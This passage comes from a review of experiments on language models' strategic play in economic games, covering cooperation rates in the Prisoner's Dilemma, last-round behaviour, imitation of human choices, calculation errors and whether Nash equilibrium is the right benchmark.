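| Trust | 0.03 (GPT-5 Nano) | 0.66 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Affonso describes the cooperation result as a 48-fold difference, but the ratio is that large mainly because the lowest value is close to zero. The gap between models is largest for cooperation, at 70 percentage points, but they also differ by 36 points in strategic depth and 23 in coordination.

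A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69–71.5% of the time and its two Haiku models about 40%. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso suggests that models learn to reason strategically from similar texts, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are. The data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because nobody varied the training.

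The overall cooperation rates also depend on the opponents. Nine of the stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, while the other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. Over ten rounds, a player who starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move cooperates once against an opponent that always defects and ten times against one that always cooperates. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like this, cooperating 93% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. Opponents' defections cannot explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after an opponent had cooperated.

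The last of ten rounds helps show whether a player cooperates only to earn more points. Before then, even a selfish player may cooperate to keep the other cooperating, but in the last round a good reputation has no further use. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in every earlier round and never in the last, as a player who wanted only points might. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Because it rarely cooperated after a defection, this figure probably means that it cooperated with most of the opponents who had just cooperated. Its written reasoning included fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests a goal beyond its own score.

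Affonso acknowledges that a model that failed to account for what the last round meant would produce the same result. Changing the goal in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. Affonso planned such a test but did not run it at scale.

### Imitation of human play

Language models learn from human writing, so they might reproduce human choices without sharing the motives behind them. Teo's May 2026 review of fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026, however, concludes that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. For most studies, its table lists the size of the difference as "not extractable" or quotes a sentence without a number. Only one entry has figures for both models and people: GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people in earlier experiments.

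Teo worked mainly from abstracts, so some of the missing numbers may well appear in the full papers. Two of the fifteen studies had no human participants, and another compared how people play against other people with how they play against models.

Teo also gives a formula for the claim that models reproduce textbook solutions. In the formula, a model's choice in a famous game equals the theoretical prediction, while a person's choice equals the prediction plus a correction δ for the limits of human reasoning. The review's only usable number contradicts this. Theory predicts no cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did.

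Simple imitation of people does not explain the newer results either. According to Affonso, people cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of such games, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some models guess about 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, which also shows that a model can predict human play without copying it.

An average close to the human one would not prove imitation, since a mixture of selfish and generous answers could produce it by accident. Teo therefore suggests checking whether a model's deviations depend on the same circumstances as people's, have a similarly lopsided distribution, change in the same way over repeated play and persist when the prompt is reworded. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instead examined Llama 3 8B before its developer trained it to follow instructions, and found the internal pull towards cooperation already there. That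 suggests the model learned it from ordinary text, although later training changed its strength.

### Errors of calculation

If a model deviates because it miscalculates, making the calculations easier should help even when the game stays the same. Nie and colleagues expanded three-action games to twelve actions by adding actions that a rational player would rule out. Their trained model solved 95% of these, compared with 1% of ordinary twelve-action games. Matrix size alone therefore did not make the model fail, but it almost always failed when it could not reduce a large game to a smaller one.

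Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar gradient in 48 random two-action games with neutral labels. Qwen 2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, Qwen 2.5 32B in 17%, Llama 3 8B in 8% and Llama 3 70B in none. The models succeeded most often where both players had a dominant action, and none came close in the twelve games whose only equilibrium requires randomising. These models answered without reasoning, which also makes it harder for a model to act on its beliefs. In Ring 11–20, where models did reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistakes did not come from miscalculating best responses.

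Sometimes an experimenter's error is recorded as a model's choice. Pechon-Elkins and Chun rechecked their first results and found that two models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 mini, had often used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded a fixed move instead. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that move was defection, and it accounted for 78% of Kimi K2's recorded choices. In an auction it was the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned no answer appeared to play perfectly.

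### One case: cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating can be a player's best response only if she believes that the other's choice mirrors her own.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied this belief by telling nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers at each level. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

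The probability of mirroring, *b*, at which a player should switch from defecting to cooperating depends on what she expects the other player to do when he does not mirror her. If he then defects, cooperating is worth 3*b* and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate if *b* is above one-third. If he instead does the opposite of what she does, cooperating is still worth 3*b* but defecting is worth *b* + 4(1 − *b*), so she should cooperate only if *b* is above two-thirds. Both assumptions appeared in the models' written reasoning, the first more often.

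Decision theorists disagree about whether such a calculation is rational. Evidential decision theory counts what a choice reveals about the other player, while causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way and defected even at 100%.

The mirror belief competes with all five explanations:

- Recall of the textbook answer would produce defection. A model could still cooperate from memory if it confused the game with the repeated version, where cooperative strategies are famous. Swapping the outcomes of the two actions would expose this.
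- Framing clearly played a part. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same score as a measure of difference. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B even cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable.
- A concern for the other player is a less likely cause here, because the models' reasoning usually cited their own payoff and rarely the group's. A direct test would tell the model that the other player has already cooperated. A player who relies on mirroring should then defect, while one who values fairness may still cooperate.
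- Imitation would lead to some cooperation without any mention of similarity, since people cooperate about 37% of the time. Eight of the nine models did not.
- Errors or noise may explain the two odd results. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of answers at 80% similarity and in none at 100%, although greater similarity only strengthens the case for cooperating.

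The next table lists similar tests for other deviations.

| Deviation | Change to make | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plays rock, paper and scissors equally often when one win counts triple | Give the moves unfamiliar names | If play improves, the model had recalled the usual solution |
| Cooperates when the action is called "cooperate" | Use neutral labels | If cooperation stops, the wording caused it |
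| Cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Reveal that the other player has cooperated | If cooperation continues, a mirror belief is not needed to explain it |
| Cooperates in the last round | Have the model state both payoffs before it chooses | If cooperation continues, a different goal is more likely than an oversight |
| Guesses 20 in the two-thirds game | Say that all the others will answer 0 | If the guess stays at 20, imitation or an error is more likely than a belief about the others |
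| Misses the equilibrium of a large game | Remove dominated actions or allow written reasoning | If play improves, the calculation was too hard |

### Is equilibrium the right standard?

Most of these experiments treat equilibrium play as the correct answer. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, the conference version of their study of 22 models, object that most evaluations rely heavily on Nash equilibrium and overlook how deeply a model reasons. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, propose instead that a model should form coherent beliefs about the other players, evaluate its possible actions and choose based on those beliefs. By that standard, a guess of 20 against people counts as a success.

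Players can also match an equilibrium's frequencies while playing badly. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is to choose heads and tails equally often. If both players alternate between them, they match those frequencies exactly, yet the same player wins every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found such cases in their data.

The main argument for keeping equilibrium as a reference point is that an experimenter can work it out from the rules and payoffs before anyone plays. Beliefs are hard to measure, and a model may not act on its stated beliefs. Teo uses equilibrium as a baseline from which to measure corrections. Kundu and colleagues also build on it. In their theory, a shared strategy is stable if nobody gains by switching when others will make the same switch with probability *b*. At *b* = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. With the payoffs above, mutual defection is stable up to *b* =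 1/3, and mutual cooperation is stable from *b* = 1/3 upward.

In zero-sum games, playing the equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent, so it is more than a convention. In the altered rock-paper-scissors game, for example, choosing scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each guarantees an average payoff of 0.

A model's play has to be compared with the equilibrium of the game it was actually given. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first compared bluffing with a target of 34%, but when they solved the game as the models had played it, the equilibrium rate for low numbers was 67%. Their Prisoner's Dilemma always lasted 15 rounds, but they had not told the models this, so the usual argument for defecting throughout did not apply. Even the corrected equilibrium predicted the models' new choices poorly. A single bluffing rate fitted to each model did at least as well as any equilibrium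 they tried.
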